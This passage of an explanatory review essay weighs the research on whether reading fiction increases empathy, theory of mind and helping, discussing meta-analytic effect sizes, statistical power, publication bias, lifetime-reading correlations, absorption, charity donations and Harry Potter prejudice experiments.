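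### How small is 0.14?

If scores follow a bell curve and g is 0.14, a randomly chosen person from the fiction group will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54 percent of the time. With no effect, it would be 50 percent.

An effect this small is very hard to detect. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, which they call 80 percent power. For two equal groups and the usual two-sided test at .05, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

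n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

The 1.96 comes from the .05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With g = 0.14, n is 800 per group, so the experiment needs about 1,600 people. With g = 0.10, the estimate for fiction against nonfiction, it needs more than 3,100. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people required, because the formula divides by the square of g.

Hardly any experiment in this literature comes near that. In Wimmer and colleagues' pool, the median group had about 50 people, which gives a power of 11 percent. Three quarters of the fiction groups had fewer than 79 people, and even with 79 in each group the power is about 14 percent, so an experiment would miss a real effect of this size about six times out of seven. The largest groups in the pool, 342 fiction readers and 189 people in a comparison group, would have given a power of roughly one in three.

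The failed replications are consistent with a small positive average effect. Even Samur's team, which tested about a thousand people across four experiments, could easily have missed an effect of 0.14.

Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. With 50 people in each group, a difference has to be at least about 0.4 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.14, every significant result in favour of fiction will be almost three times that size or more, even if the researchers did nothing wrong. An earlier significant result is therefore a poor basis for choosing the sample size of a new experiment.

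Dodell-Feder and Tamir argue that an effect this small could still be very meaningful. Social skills help people form close relationships, which contribute to health and long life, and stories are cheap, easy to distribute and pleasant to read. The argument would be good if the gain lasted and carried over into daily life. A tiny improvement across millions of readers could be worth having if it were permanent, but not if it faded by the evening. Almost all of the experiments they pooled used one short text, and few tested anyone again later.

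### Are unsuccessful experiments missing?

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The average effect across published studies will then be too high. The simplest check is to compare published experiments with unpublished ones.

In Wimmer and colleagues' data, the published experiments had an average effect of 0.18 and the unpublished ones 0.04. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). Dodell-Feder and Tamir found a gap in the same direction, 0.19 against 0.08, which was also not significant. The two pools share some experiments, so neither result independently confirms the other.

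The gap might arise because some unpublished work, which includes student dissertations and manuscripts that journals rejected, is of lower quality. It might also be due to chance, since the interval for the unpublished experiments includes both zero and 0.14. But if the missing experiments resemble the unpublished ones that researchers found, the true average is below 0.14.

Both teams also ran Egger's test, an indirect check for publication bias. Small experiments give imprecise results, so by chance some should overestimate the effect and others underestimate it. If the low estimates go unpublished, the remaining small experiments will show larger effects, on average, than the big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern by relating each effect size to its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. The test can't identify the cause of the pattern, which could also arise if, for example,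 researchers supervised participants more closely in small experiments.

Dodell-Feder and Tamir found no such relation, and if anything their smaller studies had smaller effects. Wimmer and colleagues ran the test on published experiments only and obtained a slope of 2.25 (p = .21). Taken at face value, that slope means that an experiment with 50 people per group would have an effect about 0.22 larger than one with 200 per group, a difference greater than the whole pooled effect. The true slope could also be zero, but the estimate is so uncertain that the non-significant result does little to rule out a serious bias.

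The p-curve is even less suited to the purpose. *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, explains that the method only assesses whether the significant results are compatible with all the true effects being zero, not whether publication bias exists or how many studies went unpublished.

Suppose, for example, that the true effect is 0.14, that 100 teams each test 50 people per group, and that journals print only the significant results. About 11 experiments would appear, nearly all with effects above 0.4. A p-curve might correctly show that the effect isn't zero, but readers of those journals would think it was at least three times its real size. The actual literature is not that bad, since published experiments average 0.18, so journals must have printed many weak or null results.

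Wimmer and colleagues got a much stronger p-curve result than Quinlan and colleagues and concluded that the published experiments have evidential value. They estimated that the significant tests had an average power of 71 percent. The much lower figure of 11 percent for a typical experiment assumes that the true effect is 0.14 everywhere. Both figures could be right if a minority of experiments had large effects and produced most of the significant results. In that case, we could infer little about the typical story or outcome from the evidential value of the whole set.

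The p-curve method is now in dispute. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend that researchers stop using p-curve tests. They point out that rejecting the hypothesis that every effect is zero only supports the conclusion that at least one effect isn't. They also show that stronger evidence in one study can weaken the overall result, which should not happen in a sound test. In the papers they reviewed, 84 percent of p-curves were significant for evidential value.

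The method's creators replied on their blog, Data Colada, that such reversals are possible but that a p-curve is more likely to move in the right direction. Critics had also complained that a single p-value very close to .05 can cancel out many strong results. The creators answered that their software already reports what happens when users drop the most extreme values. That is a reasonable defence of careful users, but it doesn't help the claim about fiction much, because Quinlan and colleagues' result depended on one extreme experiment.

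The tests for bias are inconclusive, and Wimmer and colleagues remain concerned that studies with null results went unpublished. The comparison with unpublished experiments is imprecise, but it seems more informative than Egger's test or the p-curve. It suggests a true average somewhat below 0.14.

### A higher estimate from a smaller pool

The newest review, by Chang in September 2026, pooled 14 effect sizes from 12 studies and found a larger effect, g = 0.23, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.35. This isn't necessarily a better estimate than the earlier ones. Chang did not register the review in advance and included only articles from peer-reviewed journals, which leaves out unpublished results that might have lowered the average.

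The pool also mixes randomised experiments with correlations between people's reading habits and their social abilities, and with a comparison of highly absorbed and less absorbed readers of a story. The correlations and the comparison can't show that the text caused the difference. Another effect size is the correlation between moral identity and prosocial behaviour in a Chinese survey, which doesn't involve reading. According to a note in the review, that correlation belongs to a separate analysis, but without it the list contains only 13 effect sizes.

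The data also appear to contain errors. For two replications, the review lists samples of 69 and 160 people next to statistical tests that would have required about 800 each. With so few studies, such errors can affect the average, and so can a single unusual result. The largest effect in the pool, 1.13, came from a Hungarian experiment with fewer than 50 people per group.

Chang reports a larger average effect for cognitive empathy and theory of mind (0.27) than for affective empathy and prosocial behaviour (0.19). As in the 2024 meta-analysis, the difference is not significant, so it can't support the idea that stories improve understanding more than they increase concern. Chang also notes that early experiments tended to be small and to find larger effects, while later ones, with more participants and preregistered plans, found smaller effects or none. Chang takes this as a sign that the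 early estimates were too high.

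## Are lifelong readers more empathic because they read?

Experiments with one short text can't show what years of reading do to a person, so researchers compare people who have read a lot of fiction with people who have read little. *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure* argues that if reading trains social skills through long practice, the clearest sign should be a positive correlation between those skills and lifetime reading. Researchers have found a small correlation, and most of the disagreement is about what causes it.

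### Separating fiction readers from other readers

Mar, Oatley and colleagues (2006) distinguished two kinds of keen reader in *Bookworms versus nerds*. Bookworms read stories, while nerds read books that explain a subject without telling a story. Both spend many hours away from other people, but the researchers expected only the bookworms to keep up their social skills, because they spend those hours following the lives of imaginary people.

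Most keen readers read both fiction and nonfiction, so the team built a version of the Author Recognition Test that scored each separately. It listed 50 authors who wrote only fiction, 50 who wrote only nonfiction that doesn't tell a story (which excluded biographers), and 40 false names. The 94 participants, from the University of Toronto community, also took the Eyes test and filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. They then watched 15 videos of unscripted interactions and answered questions with a known answer, such as which child belonged to the two adults on screen.

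Fiction scores correlated .20 with the Eyes test, just short of significance, and nonfiction scores correlated .01. The researchers then calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two measures vary together among people who are alike on other measures. They controlled for age, years of fluency in English, non-verbal reasoning, the number of false names ticked and the other kind of reading. The fiction correlation rose to .34, and the nonfiction correlation fell to -.26.

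The partial correlation of .34 is tentative. Fiction and nonfiction reading scores had a correlation of .84, so nonfiction scores alone could predict about 71 percent of the variation in fiction scores (.84 squared). The partial correlation uses only the remaining variation in fiction scores, in a sample of 94 people.

The other results were weaker. Fiction readers did slightly worse on the video test before the controls (-.19) and slightly better after them (.15), but neither result was significant. The video test and the Eyes test were almost unrelated (.02), although both are supposed to measure social perception. The correlation between fiction and empathic concern (.09) was not significant either.

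In *Exploring the link between reading fiction and empathy* (2009), Mar, Oatley and Peterson tried to rule out personality as the explanation. They controlled for gender, the tendency to be drawn into stories, and openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Fiction exposure still predicted scores on the Eyes test. Their summary for York University, *Reading Fiction Predicts People's Empathy*, says that reading fiction predicts empathy "in and of itself". That is too strong, because controlling for a few traits can't rule out all the others.

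### What the pooled correlations show

*Leisure reading and social cognition* (Mumper and Gerrig, 2017) pooled 30 studies of lifetime reading. Fiction reading correlated at .07 with empathy and .21 with mentalizing, compared with .05 and .09 for nonfiction. According to the research blog OnFiction (2017), Mumper and Gerrig considered the small effect important because greater empathy and theory of mind could benefit individuals and society. This reasoning holds only if reading causes the difference.

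The second meta-analysis in Wimmer and colleagues' 2024 paper is much larger, with 114 studies and 30,503 people. Its overall correlation of .16 covers all kinds of cognitive outcomes, and the correlations for the social ones are lower.

| Outcome | Effect sizes | r with lifetime fiction exposure | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal abilities | 50 | .43 | 18% |
| General cognitive abilities | 67 | .26 | 7% |
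| Creativity | 12 | .14 | 2% |
| Empathy | 240 | .11 | 1.2% |
| Outgroup judgments | 25 | .10 | 1% |
| Mentalizing | 35 | .09 | 0.8% |
| Moral cognition | 74 | .08 (not significant) | 0.6% |

The estimate for mentalizing is less than half of Mumper and Gerrig's. Part of the reason may be that Wimmer and colleagues count the Eyes test as empathy rather than mentalizing. That would lower their average for mentalizing and raise their average for empathy, and their empathy estimate is in fact higher than Mumper and Gerrig's.

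The average correlation was higher in published studies (.18) than in unpublished ones (.11). This gap was statistically significant, unlike the similar gap among the experiments, so the true correlations may be a little lower than those in the table.

Across all outcomes, the correlation was .16 for fiction and .09 for nonfiction. The nonfiction correlation may come entirely from people who read both. Mar reports a correlation of .60 between exposure to the two, so even if nonfiction made no difference, we would expect it to show a correlation of about .10 (.60 × .16). Nonfiction reading can't explain the fiction correlation in the same way, since .60 × .09 is only about .05. Fiction readers therefore do seem to differ from other readers, but the outcomes include verbal ability, so the difference may not be social.

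Nearly all of Mumper and Gerrig's studies came from North America and Europe. Takahashi, Himichi and colleagues (2023), in *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?*, looked for the same link in Japan. They asked 338 students how many hours a month they read and how much of that was fiction. Reading time correlated at .11 with scores on the Eyes test (p = .052), and the correlation became significant in an analysis that reduced the influence of one very low score. In their second study, with about 380 people, the correlation was .006.

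Takahashi and colleagues conclude that they replicated the association, but that seems generous, since their two results average about .05 when weighted by sample size. They suspect that splitting the Eyes test into halves spoiled the second study, and the halves did correlate at only .30. In an experiment within that study, students took half the test, spent 30 minutes reading literary fiction, reading nonfiction or doing long division, and then took the other half. Reading fiction did not improve their scores.

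The Japanese students who read more fiction did not report more concern for others. The correlation with empathic concern was -.07 in the first study and was not significant in the second.

### Who becomes a reader?

A correlation can't show whether reading makes people perceptive, perceptive people like novels, or something else causes both. All three could be true at once.

A correlation of .11 could arise even if perceptive people were only slightly keener on reading than anyone else. Mar and colleagues doubted in 2006 that naturally sociable people would choose a solitary hobby over their friends, but people can have friends and also read novels. Scores on the fantasy subscale, which measures how readily people imagine themselves into stories, correlated with fiction exposure at .22 in Toronto, .18 in Mumper and Gerrig's pool and .21 in the first Japanese study. The simplest explanation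 is that people who get absorbed in stories read more of them. But absorption can't fully explain the link between reading and the Eyes test, which remained after controlling for absorption in Toronto in 2009 and in the first Japanese study.

Education could plausibly make people both read more and score higher on empathy tests. *The effect of exposure to fiction on attributional complexity, egocentric bias* (Castano, Martingano and Perconti, 2020) is a preregistered study comparing exposure to literary and popular fiction. People with more exposure to literary fiction did better on the Eyes test, predicted average social attitudes more accurately and scored higher on attributional complexity, which is roughly a taste for complicated explanations of behaviour. People with more exposure to popular fiction scored lower on attributional complexity and did no better on the other two measures.

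Castano's theory predicts this because it holds that literary characters are harder to understand. But people also learn about literary authors at school and university, so a measure of exposure to those authors may partly reflect education. Education affected at least one result. The researchers expected readers of literary fiction to be less egocentric, but found this only after controlling for education and gender, in an analysis they had not preregistered.

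In the pooled data, the average correlation was .13 in samples of students and .21 in samples from the wider community. We would expect this difference if education were producing the link, because students have similar amounts of education. But students are also younger and have had less time to read, and the samples differed in other ways.

### How much could verbal ability explain?

Verbal ability is a more serious rival because its correlation with reading is so strong. It could also help people on the Eyes test, which depends partly on vocabulary. If verbal ability affected both reading and test scores, and reading had no other connection with the scores, the expected correlation would be the product of the two links:

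r(reading, Eyes test) = r(reading, verbal ability) × r(verbal ability, Eyes test)

The first number on the right is .43. The second comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues, which found a correlation of about .24 between intelligence and scores on the Eyes test. Wimmer and colleagues cited this finding in 2022 as a reason for caution about the test. The product is .43 × .24 = .10. The observed correlations are .11 for empathy, the category that includes the Eyes test, and .09 for mentalizing, so verbal ability alone could account for almost all of the link.

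This is a rough calculation with numbers from different groups of people, and other reasonable inputs give different answers. With Mumper and Gerrig's estimate of .21 for mentalizing, about half the link would remain unexplained. If the common cause is general cognitive ability, which correlates at .26 with reading, the product falls to .06.

The Japanese data suggest a much smaller role for vocabulary. In the second study, vocabulary had a correlation of .16 with fiction reading and .098 with the Eyes test, and the product of the two is under .02. One reason may be that these students reported how many hours they read, whereas the Author Recognition Test measures knowledge. People who easily remember new words probably also remember authors' names, so some of the .43 could come from the checklist.

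The 2006 Toronto study doesn't settle the matter because it controlled for non-verbal reasoning but not verbal ability. It did give participants definitions of the words used in the Eyes test, which should have reduced the advantage of a large vocabulary. Measuring reading, verbal ability and social skill in the same people, using a social skill test with few words, would be more informative than multiplying averages.

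Controlling for vocabulary could remove a real effect of reading. Suppose novels teach people words for feelings, and those words help them recognise feelings in others. Reading would then have improved their understanding, but the correlation would vanish once researchers compared people with equal vocabularies. The correlations look the same whether vocabulary comes before reading or results from it.

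Empathic concern is measured with a questionnaire about tender feelings, so verbal ability should matter less. But the correlations between reading and empathic concern were close to zero in both Toronto and Japan, which leaves much less to explain.

### Assigning people whole books

Random assignment solves the problem of people choosing for themselves whether to read, because it makes the groups similar on average in education, vocabulary and everything else. But it is difficult to get people to read enough.

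In a 2016 experiment, Pino and Mazza gave people a week to read a literary novel, a science fiction novel or a nonfiction book. According to Wimmer and colleagues, the literary group later did better on two tests of theory of mind, one on false beliefs and one on faces, but not on the other theory of mind tests or on any measure of shared emotion.

In 2022, Wimmer and colleagues reported two experiments that separated the effects of fiction from those of storytelling. In the first, people read roughly 6,000 words from a Susan Hill novel about a widow, from Joan Didion's memoir of losing her husband, or from a manual on grief counselling. Among the 340 people in the final sample, the groups did not differ significantly on the Eyes test, on a test of interpreting the movements of animated triangles, or on three indirect measures of moral attitudes. The researchers had excluded people who read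 too fast, including 19 percent of those assigned the novel and 31 percent of those assigned the manual, so the remaining groups may have differed in patience.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 152 students a whole book each to read in seven days. The nine books were a novel, a memoir and an expository book on each of three themes: grief, friendship and immigration. Every two days, the researchers emailed the students to ask for their page number and a one-sentence summary. They tested the students before the reading, straight afterwards and a week later.

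To measure shared emotion without a questionnaire, the researchers showed students videos of a woman telling a sad or a neutral story, and recorded how long the students looked at her eyes and how wide their pupils became. They also gave half of the Eyes test before the reading and the other half straight after it, and repeated two of the moral measures at all three sessions. The groups did not differ significantly in how any of these measures changed. On the Eyes test, the novel readers went from 75 to 74 percent correct, the memoir readers from 75 to 72 and the expository readers from 73 to 71.

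The researchers also tested helping by asking the students, right after the reading period, whether they would sign up for another long experiment, which did not exist. Since 92 of 98 said yes, the test could hardly have shown a difference.

These results are evidence against a large benefit from one book, but they don't rule out a small one. After excluding dropouts and students who had read none of their book, the experiment had only 104 students left, 40 of them novel readers. A simple comparison of those 40 with the other 64 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.56 standard deviations, which is four times the average effect of 0.14 in the pooled short-text experiments. The groups also shrank unevenly. The analysis included 78 percent of the students assigned a novel but only 56 percent of those assigned an expository book. The groups' scores had not differed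 significantly at the start, but the students who finished a textbook on close relationships may still have been unusually diligent.

The four-week randomised study, *The impact of fiction reading*, found no benefit either. It also didn't reproduce the correlation between lifetime exposure to fiction and social outcomes that longer reading assignments are meant to explain.

### What a longer study would need

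A longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time, can test whether children who read more go on to improve faster in theory of mind, or whether children with better theory of mind go on to read more. Mar and colleagues suggested in 2006 that researchers follow imaginative children to see if they take up reading earlier than others. In 2022, Wimmer and colleagues were still recommending long-term tracking of people's reading and social skills in daily life. Such studies would help show which came first, but they could miss a common cause. If a child's parents read to her every night and talk about the characters' feelings, she might become a keen reader because of the books, while the conversations make her good with people.

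Randomised studies can last much longer than a week. Mar and colleagues describe one by Schellenberg that lasted 36 weeks. He randomly assigned six-year-olds to music lessons, drama lessons or a waiting list. Only the drama pupils improved in social behaviour, by 0.57 standard deviations. But drama pupils work with other children and find out at once when they have misread someone, so we can't assume that reading alone would have the same effect.

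A similar trial of reading would be hard to run with adults. Suppose the whole correlation of .11 is causal, so that reading one standard deviation more fiction raises a person's score by 0.11 standard deviations. If a year of assigned novels added a tenth of a standard deviation to adults' lifetime reading, the expected gain would be 0.011 standard deviations. Detecting that gain with 80 percent power would take about 130,000 people in each group.

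Children are more promising subjects, because a year of stories is a large part of the reading a seven-year-old has done. The most useful missing experiment would take children who read little and randomly assign them to many months of either fiction or equally engaging nonfiction. It would test their empathy with measures that don't depend on vocabulary, and test it again long after the reading had stopped.

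## Does a story make readers more concerned for others, or more likely to help?

Most of the experiments described so far tested how well people understand others. Far fewer measured concern or gave readers a chance to help someone. Researchers who did so often also looked at transportation, which is how absorbed a reader is in a story, because they suspected that stories change only absorbed readers.

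### Are absorbed readers more helpful?

In *Transportation into a story increases empathy, prosocial behavior, and perceptual bias* (Johnson, 2012), college students read a story and then reported how absorbed they had been and how strongly they had felt emotions such as sympathy, compassion and warmth. Johnson called these feelings affective empathy, though they are closer to concern than to shared emotion. The researcher then pretended to drop some pens by accident. Students who had been more absorbed reported stronger feelings, and students with stronger feelings were more likely to help pick up the pens.

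The word "increases" in Johnson's title is too strong. No comparison group read a different text, so we can't tell whether the story made anyone more helpful. Johnson controlled for how easily the students usually became absorbed and how much empathy they usually felt, but only as well as a questionnaire can measure these traits.

*The Relationship Between Empathy and Reading Fiction* (Stansfield and Bunce, 2014) repeated part of this with 33 students and staff at a British university, again without a comparison text. They read an extract from a novel by Alexander McCall Smith about an orphaned girl in Botswana. Those who were more absorbed in the story tended to feel more for the girl (r = .60). The researchers then mentioned that South Africa alone has more than 2.5 million real orphans, and asked people to tick a box if they wanted information about a charity. Those with stronger feelings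 for the girl were more likely to tick it (p = .038). However, the analysis used nine predictors for 33 people, which is far too many for a reliable estimate, and asking for information takes almost no effort.

In 2013, Bal and Veltkamp reported two experiments that did have comparison groups. In the first, 36 Dutch students read part of a Sherlock Holmes story, and 30 read newspaper articles about riots in Libya and the nuclear disaster in Japan. In the second, 50 students read the opening chapter of José Saramago's *Blindness*, and 47 read newspaper articles. All completed the empathic concern subscale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index before reading, immediately afterwards and a week later.

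On average, concern for others changed no differently in the fiction readers than in the newspaper readers. But a week later, concern had risen in the more absorbed fiction readers relative to the less absorbed ones, and the least absorbed reported less concern than before. In each experiment, this pattern explained only about one percent of the variation in the final scores.

The evidence that fiction lowers concern in less absorbed readers is better than the evidence that it raises concern in highly absorbed ones. Bal and Veltkamp calculated the levels of absorption at which fiction readers and newspaper readers differed significantly in concern. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly at any level a reader had reported. In the second, they did so only at below-average levels, where the fiction readers ended up less concerned than the newspaper readers. The second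 experiment therefore reproduced the first only in part.

The timing is also odd, because neither experiment found the pattern straight after reading. Bal and Veltkamp had predicted this because they thought people need time to think a story over, but the priming explanation predicts the opposite.

### What if caring people are the ones who get absorbed?

If the readers who become absorbed were more helpful all along, comparing them with other readers can be very misleading.

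Suppose 100 people read the novel about the widow, and it has no effect on whether they help anyone. Fifty of them are warm-hearted, and 60 percent of these would pick up a stranger's pens. Only 20 percent of the other 50 would. The novel absorbs 40 of the warm-hearted readers and 10 of the others. We would expect 26 of the 50 absorbed readers to help (24 warm-hearted and 2 others), compared with 14 of the 50 who were not absorbed (6 and 8). Absorbed readers would help almost twice as often, even though the novel had not affected whether anyone helped. A similar group of 100 people who read something else would also include 40 helpers, so comparing the whole groups would correctly show no effect.

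A reader's mood, like their character, could mislead us here. In two studies, with 92 and 126 people, Sestir, Green and Chatham (2012), in *Emotion and transportation into fact and fiction*, found that readers were more absorbed if their mood beforehand matched the mood of the story. A reader who is already sad might be drawn into a sad story and also feel more tenderly towards other people that day, without the story causing the tenderness.

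Bal and Veltkamp's design deals with some of this. They measured concern before the reading, and in the first experiment it was only weakly related to absorption (r = .13). They also tested absorption in newspaper articles, which did not have the same effect. But people who get absorbed in a detective story may differ from people who get absorbed in a report about a nuclear disaster. Their measure of absorption also partly measured the concern that absorption was supposed to produce, because one of its three statements was "I felt sorry for some of the characters in the text".

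A better design would randomly assign absorption. Wimmer and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Johnson and colleagues that came close. Everyone read the same story, but some were told to form mental images as they read, some to concentrate on the meanings of words, and some to read for entertainment. People in the imagery group were more than three times as likely to help afterwards as those in the entertainment group. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because participants were assigned their instructions at random. It shows that the way people read a story can affect how helpful they are, but not that reading a story makes them more helpful than reading nothing.

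Absorption is difficult to control, though. Turner, at the London College of Fashion, tried to vary how engaged 93 people were with a passage of popular fiction, but failed. Choosing different kinds of text may not work either. According to FORRT's *The effects of reading material on social and non-social cognition*, a 2021 study did not reproduce an earlier finding that literary fiction absorbs readers more than nonfiction.

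Even instructions that only partly work can be useful if the researchers compare everyone as assigned. They can then estimate the effect of absorption on helping with a simple ratio:

effect of absorption = difference in helping between the groups / difference in absorption between the groups

For example, suppose the instructions raise the share of absorbed readers from 30 to 60 percent and the share who help from 20 to 26 percent. Dividing the 6-point rise in helping by the 30-point rise in absorption gives an estimate that absorption made people 20 percentage points more likely to help. This estimate applies only to readers who became absorbed because of the instructions, and it assumes that the instructions affected helping in no other way. That assumption could easily fail if telling readers to picture a suffering character reveals what the experimenter hopes to see. The experiment would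 need about 770 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 20 to 26 percent.

### Do stories raise money?

Researchers can avoid the problem of absorption by assigning people to different texts and comparing whole groups. Koopman (2015) did this with 210 people in *Empathic reactions after reading*. Each person read two texts a week apart, one about depression and one about grief for a dead child. One group read factual texts, another straightforward life stories by little-known writers, and a third literary accounts by prize-winning novelists. Afterwards, participants could donate to a charity for each problem. Koopman reports the numbers of donors in the thesis *Reading Suffering*.

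| Type of text | Readers | Gave to the depression charity | Gave to the grief charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40 | 1 (3%) | 3 (8%) |
| Life story | 84 | 14 (17%) | 14 (17%) |
| Literary | 86 | 6 (7%) | 10 (12%) |

The type of text significantly affected donations to the depression charity (p = .023) but not to the grief charity (p = .33). Only 31 people gave anything, so the result is fragile. For the depression charity, the life story and the literary text differed significantly (p = .049), but they would not have if one fewer reader of the life story had donated.

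This result fits poorly with the popular claim about literature, because the text that seemed to work was the less literary one. It was also more eventful and upsetting, with scenes of self-harm and a stay in hospital. Koopman suggests that an original style may draw attention to itself and weaken the emotional response that leads people to give. But the study used only one text of each type per topic, so we can't separate the effect of style from that of the events.

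The texts also did not significantly affect how much understanding people expressed for those who are depressed or grieving. Koopman found no significant difference in either outcome for grief, although Wimmer and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that stories about grief increased empathy.

*The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour* (Petterson, Currie and colleagues, 2022) reports larger and more tightly controlled tests, though of concern for animals instead of people. It follows up work by Małecki and colleagues, who had found that people expressed more concern for animals after reading an extract from a crime novel in which humans abuse a monkey. In a later study, a sample of 62 people still showed this effect after a week, but a separate sample of 410 people did not after two months. The story did not make people more willing to donate.

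Petterson and colleagues preregistered their experiments and recruited people in Britain online. They measured concern with statements such as "I feel personally responsible for helping animals in need". They also asked participants whether they would give £1 of their payment to an animal charity. In the first experiment, £1 was about two thirds of the payment.

| Experiment | People | The story compared with | Concern for animals | Willingness to donate |
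|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 363 | A true story about a monkey; facts about a monkey | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 1b | 121 more | An article about dark matter | Higher after the story | Higher after the story |
| 2 | 184 | A text unrelated to animals | No difference | Lower after the story |
| 3 | 290 | A true story about the same animal | Higher after the story | No significant difference |

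The reported statistics imply that the share willing to donate was about 14 percentage points higher after the story in experiment 1b and about 15 points lower in experiment 2. Experiment 1b is weaker because it wasn't a separate randomised experiment. The researchers recruited 121 new people to read about dark matter and compared them with people who had already read the monkey story. Only the story readers had answered questions about animals' minds and moral worth before being asked for money, and those questions may have made them more generous.

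Experiment 3 is the best evidence that a story can increase concern. Readers of the fictional story scored about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale than readers of the true one. But they were not significantly more willing to donate. It is also unclear why the fictional story led to more concern than the true one here but not in experiment 1a. Average concern was above 5 out of 7 in every group, so there may have been little room for it to rise.

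Having people read for longer has not produced better evidence. In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, the four-week randomised study that found no benefit of fiction, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for a total of 15 hours. They also staged a dropped-pencil test, which could have tested Johnson's idea properly, but the data were missing for 36 percent of participants and they left it out of the analysis. Chang concludes that prosocial responses appear only selectively, mainly when readers are engaged or are told to imagine the characters' minds.

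### Who gets the help?

A story might make readers care about its characters, about real people in the same situation, or about people in general. The experimental results differ for each group.

The evidence is strongest for concern about the story's own characters. In Petterson and colleagues' first experiment, readers of the fictional story agreed more strongly than readers of the factual text that they had imagined being in the monkey's position. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, several times the usual effect in this literature. The researchers call this item "empathic concern", but people can imagine a monkey's position without wanting to help it. The groups did not differ significantly on a separate set of statements about tender feelings for suffering animals in general.

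There is some evidence that concern extends to others in the same situation. Koopman's depression result supports this, but the grief result and most of the animal donations do not. Koopman's experiment also can't show that the help was specific to the people in the texts, because everyone read about both problems and could give to both charities. Of the 31 donors, 17 gave to both. A third charity, unrelated to either text, would have shown whether the stories made people more generous overall.

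Experiment 3 in the animal studies came closer to separating the two. Some people read about a monkey and others about a lizard, and then everyone rated their concern for both. The fictional stories raised concern for monkeys, lizards, animals in general and nature, whichever animal people had read about. Petterson and colleagues infer that the stories' influence is general. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the stories only put people in a mood to agree with kind-sounding statements.

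Evidence that stories make readers help unrelated strangers is very limited. It consists mainly of Johnson's dropped pens and the 2013 experiment with imagery instructions, neither of which had a comparison group that read a different text. Dodell-Feder and colleagues also cite a 2020 study that linked adults' fiction reading to later helping, but people in such a study choose how much they read. Overall, the experiments support the claim that stories make readers feel for the characters, and give weak support to the claim that stories make readers help people similar to those characters. They don't establish that stories make people kinder to strangers.

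### Is feeling for a character enough?

In her 2007 book *Empathy and the Novel*, the literary scholar Suzanne Keen accepts that readers feel strongly for characters but finds little evidence that this leads them to act for real people. She suggests that fiction may evoke such strong feelings partly because readers have no obligations to the characters. They can let their guard down because they don't have to wonder whether a widow in a novel is deceiving them or whether they ought to send her money.

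The main experiments on helping came after Keen's book, and in two of them the readers who felt most also helped most. Defenders of fiction can cite these results against her, but they are correlational and don't settle the question. Koopman tested it more directly by telling some participants that their story was fiction and others that it was true. If fiction lowers people's guard, those told that their story was fiction should have felt more for the characters, and if it also frees them from any obligation to act, they should have given less. The label made no significant difference to either, although with so few donors the experiment could have detected only a large effect on giving. Keen's doubt about whether readers act still seems justified, but this experiment doesn't support her explanation for it.

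The philosopher Gregory Currie, a co-author of the animal experiments, has raised the possibility that stories make people less caring. Wimmer and colleagues summarise his argument, which draws on research into moral self-licensing. People who have just done something good, or been reminded of their own goodness, tend to allow themselves to behave worse. A reader who has cried over the widow may feel she has shown that she is caring, and then not call her own widowed neighbour.

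Currie would predict the fall in donations after the violent monkey story. But in that story a monkey was burnt with a cigarette and given electric shocks, so readers may have been upset and wanted to finish the survey. The fall could also be a chance result, since donations went the other way in experiment 1b. Bal and Veltkamp's results fit Currie's idea badly. If feeling for characters gave people permission to care less, concern should have fallen most in the absorbed readers, but it fell in the unabsorbed ones. Johnson's most sympathetic readers were also the most helpful, although they may have been helpful people whom the story made slightly less helpful.

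An experimenter could test licensing directly by having people read a moving story, then telling a random half of them that their reaction showed how compassionate they are. If Currie is right, that half should give less to charity than the others.

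## Can stories also make people care less?

Currie's argument about moral licensing would apply to any moving story, whatever its subject. Stories could also reduce concern more directly, through their content. If readers learn attitudes from stories, they could learn tolerance or contempt, depending on the story. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on prejudice. Prejudice limits whom people are willing to care about, but it isn't the same as a lack of concern, since someone can think well of refugees and still do nothing for them.

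### Harry Potter and prejudice

Vezzali, Stathi and colleagues (2015) tested whether the Harry Potter novels improve attitudes towards stigmatised groups in the real world, in *The greatest magic of Harry Potter*. In the novels, the villain Voldemort believes that only wizards of pure magical descent should hold power, and Harry befriends members of the groups that wizards with this belief despise.

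The first study was an experiment with 34 Italian primary school children. Once a week for six weeks, a researcher read passages from the Harry Potter novels to small groups and led a discussion. Half of the children heard passages about prejudice, such as one in which a classmate insults Harry's friend Hermione for having non-magical parents. The other half heard unrelated passages, such as one in which Harry buys a wand. The other two studies were surveys that asked people how many of the seven books they had read.

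| Study | People | Attitudes towards | Overall result | Who seemed to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, experiment | 34 children | Immigrants | Fell by about 0.2 points out of 5 in both groups | Children who most wanted to be like Harry |
| 2, survey | 117 Italian high school students | Gay people | Almost no correlation with books read (.05) | Students who most wanted to be like Harry |
| 3, survey | 71 British undergraduates | Refugees | Slight negative correlation with books read (-.10) | Students who least wanted to be like Voldemort |

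On average, the passages about prejudice did not improve the children's attitudes. Among children whose wish to be like Harry was one standard deviation above average, those who heard these passages ended up about a point more favourable to immigrants than those who heard other passages. Among children one standard deviation below average, those who heard the passages about prejudice ended up about half a point less favourable, though this difference was not statistically significant. The benefit may not have come from the story, because the children who heard about prejudice also spent six sessions with an adult discussing the harm it does.

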